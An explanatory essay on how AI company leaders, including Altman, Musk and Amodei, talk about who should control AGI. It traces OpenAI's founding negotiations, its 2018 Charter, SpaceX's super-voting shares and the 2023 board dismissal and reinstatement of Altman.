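# What AI Executives Say About Who Should Control AGI, Including Their Own Power

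## The companies, their leaders and what control of AGI means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A small number of companies are trying to build it, and their leaders have said for years that no one person or company should control it. Over the same years, the companies have become enormously valuable and their leaders have become more powerful. The leaders have suggested several alternatives to control by one person or company: a board that can dismiss the chief executive, democratic oversight, government ownership, shared benefits, models that anyone can download, and AI systems that decide for themselves.

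Companies define AGI differently. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Others require the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is a stricter standard because people can do many things that nobody is paid for. The definition matters because a company that promises to behave in a certain way once AGI arrives, and also decides what counts as AGI, has some say over when its promise takes effect. Superintelligence is a step beyond AGI and means AI that is far more capable than any human in nearly every field.

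### The speakers

Frontier companies train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Most of the people in the table run one of these companies, or the part of a larger company that does this work. The table includes Jensen Huang because Nvidia supplies much of the hardware.

| Leader | Company | Position in 2026 | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | Chief executive | Makes ChatGPT |
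| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | Chief executive | Makes the Claude models |
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | Co-founder of DeepMind; chief executive as of July | Google's AI laboratory; makes the Gemini models |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX, which bought xAI in February | Founder, chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman | Rockets, satellites and the Grok models |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | Founder and chief executive | Owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp; trains its own models |
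| Mustafa Suleyman | Microsoft AI | Chief executive of the division | Microsoft's AI products and models |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | Chief executive | Designs the chips on which much of the industry trains its models |

SpaceX acquired Musk's AI company, xAI, which became SpaceXAI in July 2026, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. In October President Donald Trump called for a shift toward the term "Super Intelligence", and Musk answered that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, according to Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. Microsoft also has a Superintelligence team, led by Ali Farhadi. He described to Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, a long-term mission of self-sufficiency, with Microsoft building its own frontier models. Both names describe an ambition and are not evidence that anyone has built superintelligence.

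These seven people differ in how much authority they have to commit their companies. Musk holds most of the votes in SpaceX, so nobody inside it can outvote him on what it will do. Altman and Amodei answer to boards. Hassabis and Suleyman run units inside much larger companies, and a pledge from Suleyman about Microsoft's models holds only if Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and the board are willing to back it.

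### Some corporate terms

A nonprofit has no owners to receive its surplus, and its directors run it for a stated purpose. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still oversees its business. A public benefit corporation has shareholders and seeks profit, but its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. The law largely lets the directors decide how to balance the two. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations.

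Super-voting shares carry more votes each than ordinary shares, which lets a founder outvote the other owners. Suppose a founder owns a fraction *f* of a company, all of it in shares with ten votes each, and everyone else holds shares with one vote. The founder then casts 10*f* / (10*f* + 1 − *f*) of the votes. That is a majority, enough to win every ordinary vote, if *f* is more than one eleventh, or about 9% of the company.

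SpaceX uses this ten-to-one ratio. Its public Class A shares carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. SpaceX's June share-offering document, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), projected that Musk would hold about 82.4% of the votes after the listing. Fortune (2026) reported that large investors had objected the month before in a letter, in which they put Musk's holding at 79% of the votes and 42% of the equity. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026), an American association of pension funds and other large shareholders, then pointed out that Class B holders, voting on their own, also elect 51% of the directors for as long as a single Class B share exists. This right does not depend on the ten-to-one weighting.

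The investors argue that shareholders should have a say in proportion to the risk they bear, with one vote per share. But nobody has to buy the shares, and the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* says many investors may gladly accept a weak vote in exchange for a stake in a company that developed reusable rockets and operates the largest satellite internet network in the world. That may settle the dispute between Musk and his shareholders, but it does little for anyone worried about AGI. People who own no SpaceX shares would also live with the consequences of its models, and one vote per share would move power from Musk to pension funds and asset managers without giving the general public any more say.

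Open weights affect control of a model rather than control of the company that developed it. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a developer that releases them lets anyone download, run and modify the model. The developer cannot take the copies back, so it gives up most of its control over how people use that model, though it still decides what to train next.

### What control can mean

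An executive who says that nobody should control AGI could mean at least six things by "control": owning the company that builds it, appointing and dismissing the company's leaders, deciding what the company trains and releases, deciding how people may use the models, receiving the profits, or, for a government, overruling whoever does the rest. Different people or institutions often hold these powers. Musk owns less than half of SpaceX's equity but still picks its board. A nonprofit can appoint the directors of a company whose profits go mostly to other people. A leader can therefore truthfully disclaim one kind of control while holding another, which makes much of what executives say about power sound more generous than it is.

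Control over how AI is used is the kind of control that has led to open conflict with a government. Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its models for fully autonomous weapons. Gautam Mukunda wrote in *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too*, a 2026 Bloomberg column published in The Star, that the two were soon "at war" over it. A private company was deciding what a military could do with a tool it wanted, through its terms of use and without any change in ownership.

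Nadella had warned that "there is no societal permission" for a future in which a handful of companies collect the profits from AI. Mukunda thinks the greater danger is who captures the power. He argues that wealth can grow for everybody at once, but power is zero-sum. If the heads of AI companies sit as equals with heads of government at a G7 summit, as Mukunda says they did in 2026, then elected leaders have less power. One can doubt that power is strictly zero-sum, since a well-run court system arguably leaves everyone more able to get things done, and still accept that a company can share its profits without sharing its decisions. For example, it could send every household a monthly cheque and still decide alone what its next model would do.

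Governments also have power over AI companies. In the summer of 2026 the US government twice stepped in to restrict or delay access to frontier models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. The administration had publicly championed deregulation, but acted once officials grew afraid of cyberattacks. A government can go much further and nationalize a company, or take it into state ownership. Mukunda's example is the British East India Company, a private corporation that taxed, judged and policed much of India with an army of some 260,000 men, about twice the size of Britain's own. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, when the company had ruled for about a century, Britain nationalized it and took over its lands and army. Mukunda tells the story as a warning about delay. It is also a reason not to assume that state control is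 a remedy, since Indians passed from the rule of a company to the rule of a foreign crown and had no vote over either.

### Formal and effective control

Suppose a restaurant owner holds all the shares, signs the lease and can dismiss the head chef at any time. The chef hired the cooks, keeps the recipes in her head and knows the regular customers, and everyone understands that if she leaves, the cooks will follow her to a new place across the street. So when the owner wants to take fish off the menu and the chef disagrees, the owner gives way.

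The owner in this story has formal control, which is power that law or a company's documents give someone, such as the right to appoint or dismiss directors. The chef has effective control, which is the ability to get one's way in practice, whether or not the documents grant it. A stranger who read the restaurant's documents would wrongly conclude that the owner was in charge, and the owner might believe this too until the two seriously disagreed.

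AI companies are prone to this gap. Their value lies largely in a few hundred or a few thousand skilled people, whom rivals would hire within days. They also need vast amounts of money and computing power, so an investor or chip supplier who can withhold either has influence even without a board seat. OpenAI's directors encountered this gap in November 2023, when they used their formal power to dismiss Altman but he returned within days.

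Musk has both kinds of control at SpaceX. Only a vote of the Class B shares can remove him as chief executive, as chairman or from the board, and he holds most of those shares. The investors whose letter Fortune described concluded that, "as a mathematical matter", he can lose his job only by voting against himself. Musk also built the company and has the loyalty of many who work there, but he would not need that loyalty to survive a revolt, whereas Altman did.

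Governments have the same gap. On paper a legislature can overrule any company within its borders, but its members need to win elections, and companies can spend money on those. Mukunda writes that in the 1770s nearly a quarter of the House of Commons held East India Company stock or drew its pay. In 2026 AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on a single Democratic primary for a New York seat in Congress. The winner had co-sponsored a state AI safety bill that the industry opposed, but Mukunda argues that the spending can still give the industry influence, because every American politician now knows what it will spend against a candidate it dislikes and may be afraid to oppose it. That may be true, but it is a guess about what politicians think, and this race is weak support for it because different AI firms and executives backed different candidates. The two interventions of that summer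 are better evidence of how much power the government has, and they suggest that Washington could still get its way when it was frightened enough.

### Four kinds of statement

When executives talk about control, they may describe their own power, warn of a danger, propose a policy, or make a promise. Only a promise can be broken, so a listener who confuses promises with the other kinds of statement will find too much hypocrisy or too little. Still, each kind can be compared with what the speaker does.

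SpaceX told prospective shareholders that Musk "will be able to control the outcome of matters requiring shareholder approval." This description is about as reliable as such statements get, because securities law punishes companies that mislead investors in a prospectus. An executive who plays down his own power on a podcast takes no comparable risk. It makes sense to check his account against the company's documents, and then against what happened the last time somebody there tried to overrule him.

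Warnings are harder to score because they don't commit the speaker to anything. In August 2026 Altman said he was worried that a few powerful companies were dominating the development of AI, according to TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*. OpenAI is one of those companies. In November he warned of a different loss of control, saying that he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, agreed that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea", according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*. If OpenAI grows more dominant next year, Altman will not have broken a promise, but it is fair to ask whether he is acting as if he believes the August warning. The answer is rarely clear, because a person who sincerely fears concentrated power may also think that a less careful rival would take his place if he held back.

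A proposal should be judged by who would gain from it and whether the speaker still works for it when it is against his interests. By July 2026 Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had each published a plan for a body to oversee frontier models, though they differed on how much of the final say government should have. Axios noted that their companies already have the lawyers and technical staff to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups would struggle. Critics therefore fear regulatory capture, in which rules meant to restrain an industry end up protecting its largest members. A rule may be good even if an executive would profit from it, but his support for it is then weaker evidence of self-restraint.

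Some proposals allow a more direct check, because the speaker's company could carry out its part now. In September 2026, Suleyman told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that the leading laboratories should coordinate on safety, which would mean disclosing their models' capabilities to third parties. Coordination requires several companies, but no law stops Microsoft from disclosing first. Microsoft might have a good reason to wait, such as to avoid giving rivals useful information, but that reason would no longer apply once the others had disclosed.

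In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-minded project that came close to AGI first, and to help that project instead. How far others can rely on a promise depends on whether it is a credible commitment, meaning one they can believe because breaking it would be damaging, visible or impossible. Musk's control of SpaceX is credible in this sense because it rests on voting rights in the company's charter. An executive can abandon a promise made in an interview with almost no consequence, and if the promise was vague, it can lapse without anyone being able to tell when.

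The kinds of statement also overlap. "My board can fire me" is grammatically a description, but an audience deciding whether to trust the speaker will probably also hear something like a promise to leave the board that power. If the board later loses it, the speaker can reply that the sentence was true when he said it.

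## The founding claim that no one person should control AGI

The claim that no one person should control AGI is the oldest of these statements, and it goes back to the emails in which Altman and Musk planned OpenAI. In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that if so, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first." He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects this exchange and many others that Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's blog posts made public.

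Google owned DeepMind, Hassabis's laboratory. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if it won, given "their one mind to rule the world philosophy." The emails contain no evidence that Hassabis held such a philosophy. When Musk testified in 2026, he traced his fear to Larry Page, Google's co-founder. He said Page had told him it would be fine if AI wiped out humanity so long as AI survived, and had called him a "speciesist" for objecting, according to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. This is Musk's account of a private conversation, and it concerns Page's attitude to safety rather than Hassabis's ambitions.

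The founders' alternative was to spread AI widely. Altman wrote in June 2015 that the aim was "individual empowerment", because a distributed future seemed safest to him. In the same email he proposed that five people govern the project: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. They would use the technology for the good of the world, and where it wasn't obvious what that meant, "the 5 of us would decide." Musk replied, "Agree on all." Neither founder seems to have seen a conflict between distributing AI widely and leaving the hard decisions to five rich men. By April 2016 Musk was describing OpenAI's purpose more strictly. He wrote that they had created it because AI's power should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person".

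### The 2017 negotiations

By the summer of 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed far more computing power than donations would buy, and they began to design a for-profit company. That August, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and OpenAI's leading scientist, discussed their worries with Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI. Zilis reported to Musk that they seemed unwilling to negotiate on one demand, an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would ever have absolute control of AGI.

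They were prepared to give Musk nearly full control for the first two or three years. Sutskever had written in July that, with the right algorithm, there might be a real chance of AGI in as little as four years, so Musk's control would probably have ended before AGI arrived. Musk answered Zilis, "This is very annoying. Please encourage them to go start a company."

The talks continued, with Musk seeking 50% to 60% of the equity. Brockman and Sutskever themselves proposed a structure that would give Musk a bare majority and each of them 11%, according to Local News Matters. They could not agree with Musk on whether his control would ever end.

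In an email on September 13, Musk proposed that his investment round appoint four directors and that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", because the board would grow to 12 people and perhaps to 16. His four seats would give him 57% of the votes on a board of seven. Adding one director would end his majority by reducing his share to half, and a board of 16 would reduce it to 25%, which he called his minimum comfort level.

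But under the same plan, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two directors could keep a newcomer out, and Musk would have appointed four, so his control would have changed quickly only if he allowed it. The loophole may have been an accident, since Musk wrote the email after midnight, said he was "super tired" and called the terms approximate, but it would have had the same effect.

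A week later Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI." He had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but they wrote that he had shown them during the negotiation that absolute control was "extremely important" to him. They recalled him saying that he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he also said he hated the job. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship." They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one, and argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

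Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. As in the restaurant example, he was offering them effective control, like the chef's, while he would have formal control, like the owner's. They refused, arguing that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter more than any individual in it.

The email was almost as hard on Altman. They praised him as a counterbalance to Musk and said he had stood his ground on long-term control while they were ready to ignore it. But they could not fully trust his judgment, because "we don't understand your cost function", meaning they could not tell what he was trying to achieve. His reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed. They asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals. They also admitted that the prospect of money had made them careless about control, and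 that they had not pushed because their equity seemed good enough.

Musk replied within ten minutes that this was "the final straw" and that he would stop funding OpenAI until Brockman and Sutskever committed to stay. He wrote that otherwise he was a fool paying for their start-up. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. He told Zilis that he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever and had found their messages childish at times. As far as the emails show, Altman never answered the pair's question about his motives.

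### Tesla

Musk next wanted to put OpenAI inside Tesla, his car company. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google." Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Tesla, suggested to Musk that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow," so that revenue from self-driving cars would pay for AI research. Musk endorsed the idea and forwarded it to Sutskever and Brockman, though he thought even Tesla had only a small chance of becoming a counterweight to Google.

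In "Honest Thoughts," Sutskever and Brockman had already objected to buying a chip company through Tesla, because Tesla's duty to earn its shareholders the highest possible return did not match OpenAI's mission. Merging OpenAI with Tesla would have raised the same problem on a larger scale and put the whole laboratory under a company that Musk ran. In notes from November 2017, which OpenAI published in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Brockman ranked the nonprofit above Tesla and a new for-profit with "appropriate control structure" above both. He also wrote, "the true answer is that we want him out." Musk left the board in February 2018.

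### What Altman and Musk said under oath

Altman and Musk both testified about these events in the spring of 2026, in the lawsuit Musk later lost over OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Altman said that the founders started OpenAI partly because they did not think AGI could be under any one person's control, "no matter how good their intents are" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He described a "particularly hair-raising moment" when his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, and Musk suggested that it might pass to his children.

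Altman testified that Musk first wanted a 90% stake in OpenAI and later softened, but "it always was a majority", according to Arab News' *Musk ‘wanted 90 percent’ of OpenAI, Altman tells feisty tech titan trial*. Altman also testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

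Musk said new investors would have diluted his majority, as they had at Tesla, where he said his stake had fallen to about 15%. OpenAI's side replied that he had given no assurance that this would happen (Ortutay, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*, 2026). Musk also accused his co-founders of going back on their agreement. He thought they really wanted a for-profit company in which they held as many shares as possible (Bloomberg, *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, 2026).

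The 2017 emails support parts of both stories. Musk did write at the time that his control would shrink, so he did not invent the dilution plan for the jury. But the others were worried about a majority that would end only with its holder's consent, and they had asked for an ironclad agreement. Zilis is a good witness for Altman's claim about the founding principle, because she worked for Musk and recorded Sutskever and Brockman's version of it in August 2017. It is harder to tell how much the principle motivated Altman himself. He was the only other candidate for chief executive, according to Brockman's testimony in Cyprus Mail (2026), so every argument against giving Musk control also helped Altman.

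### The Charter of 2018

In April 2018 Altman sent Musk a draft of the Charter, a statement of the principles OpenAI would follow. Musk replied, "Sounds fine." In the published text, OpenAI promises to use any influence it gains over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power."

The Charter's commitment is weaker than the one Sutskever and Brockman had wanted from Musk, which was a guarantee about who would control the company. The Charter's promise covers how people use AI and includes no rule about who may control OpenAI, so a chief executive who held every vote could have signed it. The word "unduly" implies that some concentration of power is acceptable, and the Charter does not provide for anyone outside OpenAI to judge how much.

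OpenAI's more unusual promise was to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

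Few companies promise to help a rival win, and the pledge appears to be a serious sacrifice, but OpenAI would decide whether a rival was close to building AGI, cared about safety and had good values. It could probably find fault with anyone's values. In 2018 DeepMind was the laboratory most likely to build AGI first, but it was also the least likely to qualify for OpenAI's help, because the founders had started OpenAI out of distrust of DeepMind.

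The pledge is also in tension with the founding claim. When a competitor joins the leader, the race slows down, but the leader loses a rival that might have kept it in check. Losing that rival is safe only if several people already share control of the leading project. The term "value-aligned" does not clearly require shared control, so a project controlled by one well-meaning person might qualify.

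### The argument, premise by premise

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have written the argument out in full, but its parts are in the emails and in Altman's testimony:

1. Whoever controls AGI will have exceptional power over other people.
2. Nobody can verify that a controller's intentions are good, or rely on them to stay good.
3. Therefore no one person should control AGI, and control of it must be divided.

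Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, defended the first premise at the trial. He testified that whichever company developed AGI first would have "a very big advantage" and a growing lead, according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. Musk's lawyers paid Russell $5,000 an hour, but the argument also applies to Musk, who is trying to build AGI.

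OpenAI's history is some evidence that a lead in AI may not last. In December 2018 Musk put its chance of being relevant beside Google at 0%, "Not 1%", unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. Its resources did change, and by the time of the trial it was valued at $852 billion. A latecomer with enough money could catch up. AGI might be different, because a company could use it to design its successor and so extend the lead, but that is a prediction, and the size of the effect is uncertain. The argument against one person controlling AGI may not depend on a lasting lead, because someone who controls a system that does most intellectual work better than people could be very hard to oppose even if they had two or three rivals.

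The 2017 emails are unusually good evidence for the second premise. Four people who worked together and had every reason to understand one another could not agree on what any of them wanted. Even private papers don't settle what a person wants. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Brockman asked himself in his 2017 journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In the same journal he wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert the nonprofit into a company without Musk. He was presumably sincere both times. Good intentions also last only as long as the person who has them, so the question about Musk's death was fair to ask of anybody.

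But the conclusion does not quite follow. The intentions of a board or a government are no easier to verify than those of one person, so the argument also needs the premise that several people of doubtful motives are safer than one. Brockman gave a version of this premise in March 2016, when he wrote that many agents of similar capability "could keep any one bad actor in check." This is plausible if their interests differ and each can stop the others, but it fails if they collude or if one can do terrible damage before the rest can respond.

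Musk wrote in 2017 that the board should have about 16 members "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world". Sixteen people are better than one, but everyone else would still have no say. If one person should not control AGI because nobody can verify their intentions, then neither should a small group that no outsider can overrule. This reasoning leads to some form of outside control over the company itself, although the founders did not take it that far.

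Altman testified that Musk trusted only himself to make decisions that were not obvious to others but would "turn out to be correct." Musk's view deserves consideration because some founders do see what a committee would miss, and a divided company may lose to a rival with one determined owner. But a founder's mistake with AGI could harm everyone, while a mistake with an ordinary product mostly hurts investors who chose the risk.

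### Why start another competitor?

Fear of Google was a good reason to want a check on it, but less clearly a reason to found a rival, which would add to the pressure to hurry. Anyone who distrusts the current leaders can make the same argument for starting another company. Seven of OpenAI's leaders left to form Anthropic, and Musk launched xAI in 2023. The judge in his lawsuit remarked that, despite the risks Musk described, he was "creating a company that is in the exact same space".

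Altman gave his reply in his first email, where he argued that AI was coming anyway, so the only choice was who built it. The Charter added that a company had to be at the cutting edge to influence the outcome, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient." The pledge to assist a safer project was meant to restrain the resulting competition.

The argument that AGI will be built anyway is weak because a new competitor may bring it about sooner, leaving less time for safety work. Competition also reinforces itself. If companies believe that the first to reach AGI will gain a decisive advantage, slowing down looks risky too, as eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* explains. Karpathy warned in 2018 that a laboratory that published its research but could not keep up with Google might just be helping Google for free.

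Still, OpenAI became a serious rival to Google, which now has less chance of controlling AGI alone than it would have had otherwise. Whether that was worth a faster race depends on how much safer the new company is than the one it was founded to counter. Sutskever and Brockman judged Musk by roughly this standard in 2017. By his own testimony, xAI does poorly by that standard, since he agreed that being a for-profit company created "some safety risk" there. He also now holds most of the votes in xAI's parent, SpaceX.

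In a podcast interview that came up at the trial, OpenAI's Sam Altman was asked whether he trusted himself with the power of being first to AGI. According to California Insider, he paused, then gave what he called a standard response, that no one person should have total control over it. He said he wanted "a robust governance system" instead.

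## A board that can fire the chief executive

Nine months before that podcast interview, Altman had talked as if OpenAI already had such a system. At a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco in June 2023, the journalist Emily Chang told him he had an incredible amount of power and asked why anyone should trust him. "You shouldn't," he replied. He said people should not trust any one person with this technology, and that he held no super-voting shares. "The board can fire me. I think that's important," he added, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman*. He also wanted the board to be "democratised to include all of humanity" over time, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Sam Altman Already Knew He was Going to Get Fired*.

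Musk could not truthfully have said the same about SpaceX. Altman's remark about humanity was only an aspiration. He gave no date or method, and he later said the board was shrinking at the time because its members could not agree on whom to add. But the board did have the power to fire him, and it used that power five months after he spoke.

### Why the board could fire him

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and can vote them out over an unpopular decision, but a nonprofit has no shareholders. When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, it left the nonprofit's board in control of the new company and put the mission ahead of investors' returns. All investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake" (OpenAI 2019), and a large purple box at the start of the paperwork drew their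 attention to this.

The new company, which OpenAI called "capped-profit," limited investors' returns, and anything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by 2023 but had no seat on its board. The venture capital firms also had no say in the board's decisions, according to *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023). Karen Brenner of New York University told Confino that it was unusual for people who supply so much capital to have no voice in how a company uses it. The founders had designed the structure so that the board could disappoint investors and remain in place.

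By November 2023, six directors remained. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at a Georgetown University policy center. The nonprofit had protected its board from investors much better than from staff. Dismissing Altman took four votes, so the outsiders needed the support of Brockman or Sutskever, who both worked under him.

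As a more personal safeguard, Altman had also once told Brockman and Sutskever that he would resign as chief executive if they both asked him to. All three men confirmed the pact to Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker for a 2026 investigation, which thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes at length. Brockman called the pact informal and "purely altruistic". The board was alarmed when it found out, because the chief executive had in effect chosen two of his subordinates to judge him.

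### Five days in November

On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed him from the board. They said in a public statement that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for them to do their job, but they gave no examples (OpenAI (2023)). They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman, expecting him to stay as an employee, but he quit. Nadella, whose company had invested the $13 billion, heard about the dismissal one minute before the public did.

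Accounts of Altman's first reaction differ. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he accepted the decision "very quickly" and began to plan a new research effort, until OpenAI's executives told him on Friday evening that they were going to fight it (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*). Farrow and Marantz write that he flew home that day and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". Altman told them his phone records showed more than twelve hours of calls a day. He may have been resigned on Friday afternoon and fighting by Saturday, when he says two directors phoned to ask about his return.

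The talks went badly. On one call the directors pressed Altman to acknowledge a pattern of deception, and people on the call remember him replying, "I can't change my personality." At some point he texted Murati to ask whether things were going well or badly, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." Her message became a popular internet joke when lawyers produced it in court, according to Fortune (2026).

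Murati wanted to rehire Altman and Brockman. On Sunday night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Altman remembers this as the low point of the weekend. Microsoft then announced it would hire Altman and Brockman, and Nadella said anyone else who wanted to leave OpenAI should come too.

On Monday the staff published a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Early that day Fortune (2023) counted more than 500 signatures from a staff of 700. By the evening Confino put the number at more than 700 out of roughly 750. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes the employees telling the directors that they were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". Sutskever signed the letter three days after voting for the dismissal, and apologized publicly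 for his part. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that the board as a whole still held out and was prepared to find out whether the employees would really quit.

The board gave in late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat. Altman told the staff that OpenAI had not lost a single employee or customer (OpenAI).

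### How the power became unusable

The directors kept all their formal powers. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the three outsiders had three of the four votes and could have kept Shear in the job, but the likely result of using those votes had changed.

On Friday the directors were choosing between OpenAI with Altman and OpenAI without him. By Monday the second option had become an OpenAI with almost no staff, while Altman and his researchers carried on the same work at Microsoft, with no nonprofit board overseeing them and no cap on profits. A director who cared only about the mission had a good reason to give in, because winning the dispute might have meant losing control over the technology.

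Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat much more believable. Mass resignations are usually hard to organize because everyone worries about being the only one to leave, and an open invitation from a rich employer removes most of that risk. Microsoft also supplied the computing power that ran OpenAI's models, which gave it a second way to hurt the company, though Nadella may never have needed to mention it. Shivon Zilis, the former director who had once been Musk's liaison, testified that Nadella described Microsoft at the time as being "below them, above them, around them". She found this "terrifying", according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026).

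Employees also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy stock from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The day after the dismissal, the technology publication The Information reported that the deal was in doubt, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023). The deal resumed once Altman returned, and the buyers planned to take up to $1 billion of stock, The Information later reported. If all of it had come from 750 employees, they would have received an average of about $1.3 million each. Many employees probably admired Altman and believed the board had endangered the mission, but the sale gave them a reason to sign even if they had no opinion about him. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of how many thought the board was wrong.

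The directors made their position worse by not explaining why they fired Altman. Employees had only a single sentence about candor to weigh against a chief executive they knew. Murati testified in 2026 that Altman had undermined her, set executives against each other and told different people opposite things. She still wanted him back that weekend, because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". If even she took his side, the board had little chance of persuading people who had never had a problem with him.

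Altman's lack of equity may also have mattered. He had presented it in June as a sign that he was not in it for the money. But a founder with a large stake who wrecks his company in a fight with the board also wrecks his own fortune, and Altman had no direct stake to lose. (Musk's lawyer later pointed out that he had held an indirect interest through another investment.)

### The outside review

The new board asked the law firm WilmerHale to examine what had happened. Taylor and Summers oversaw the work. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary about a page long.

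WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or what OpenAI had told investors and customers. It found that the directors had acted quickly, without warning important partners, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and that they had not expected to destabilize the company. The firm concluded that they had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" (OpenAI). Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024).

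This is rather weak as an exoneration, which is how people have often taken it. Very little that a chief executive does *mandates* removal, and boards dismiss people for much less. WilmerHale also concluded that the directors' public statement had accurately described their reasons, which means they did dismiss him because they thought he was not candid with them. The summary leaves open whether they were right about that.

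The board did not publish the full report, and Farrow and Marantz heard that many current and former employees were shocked by how little the board disclosed. Altman said he believed every director who joined after his return had been briefed orally on the findings. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors said doubts about the review might make another one necessary. Zilis testified that the review's secrecy troubled her more than anything else about the affair.

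When the review ended, Altman rejoined the board and three new directors were added: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer; and Fidji Simo, the head of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. OpenAI also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

### What the dismissed directors said

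Toner gave her account on a podcast in May 2024. In October 2023, she had co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with Anthropic's. She said Altman then began lying to other directors to push her off the board, while they were "already talking pretty seriously about whether we needed to fire him", according to Fortune (2024). If this is accurate, Altman was trying to remove a director while the directors were considering removing him, and on a board of six, one seat could have decided the outcome.

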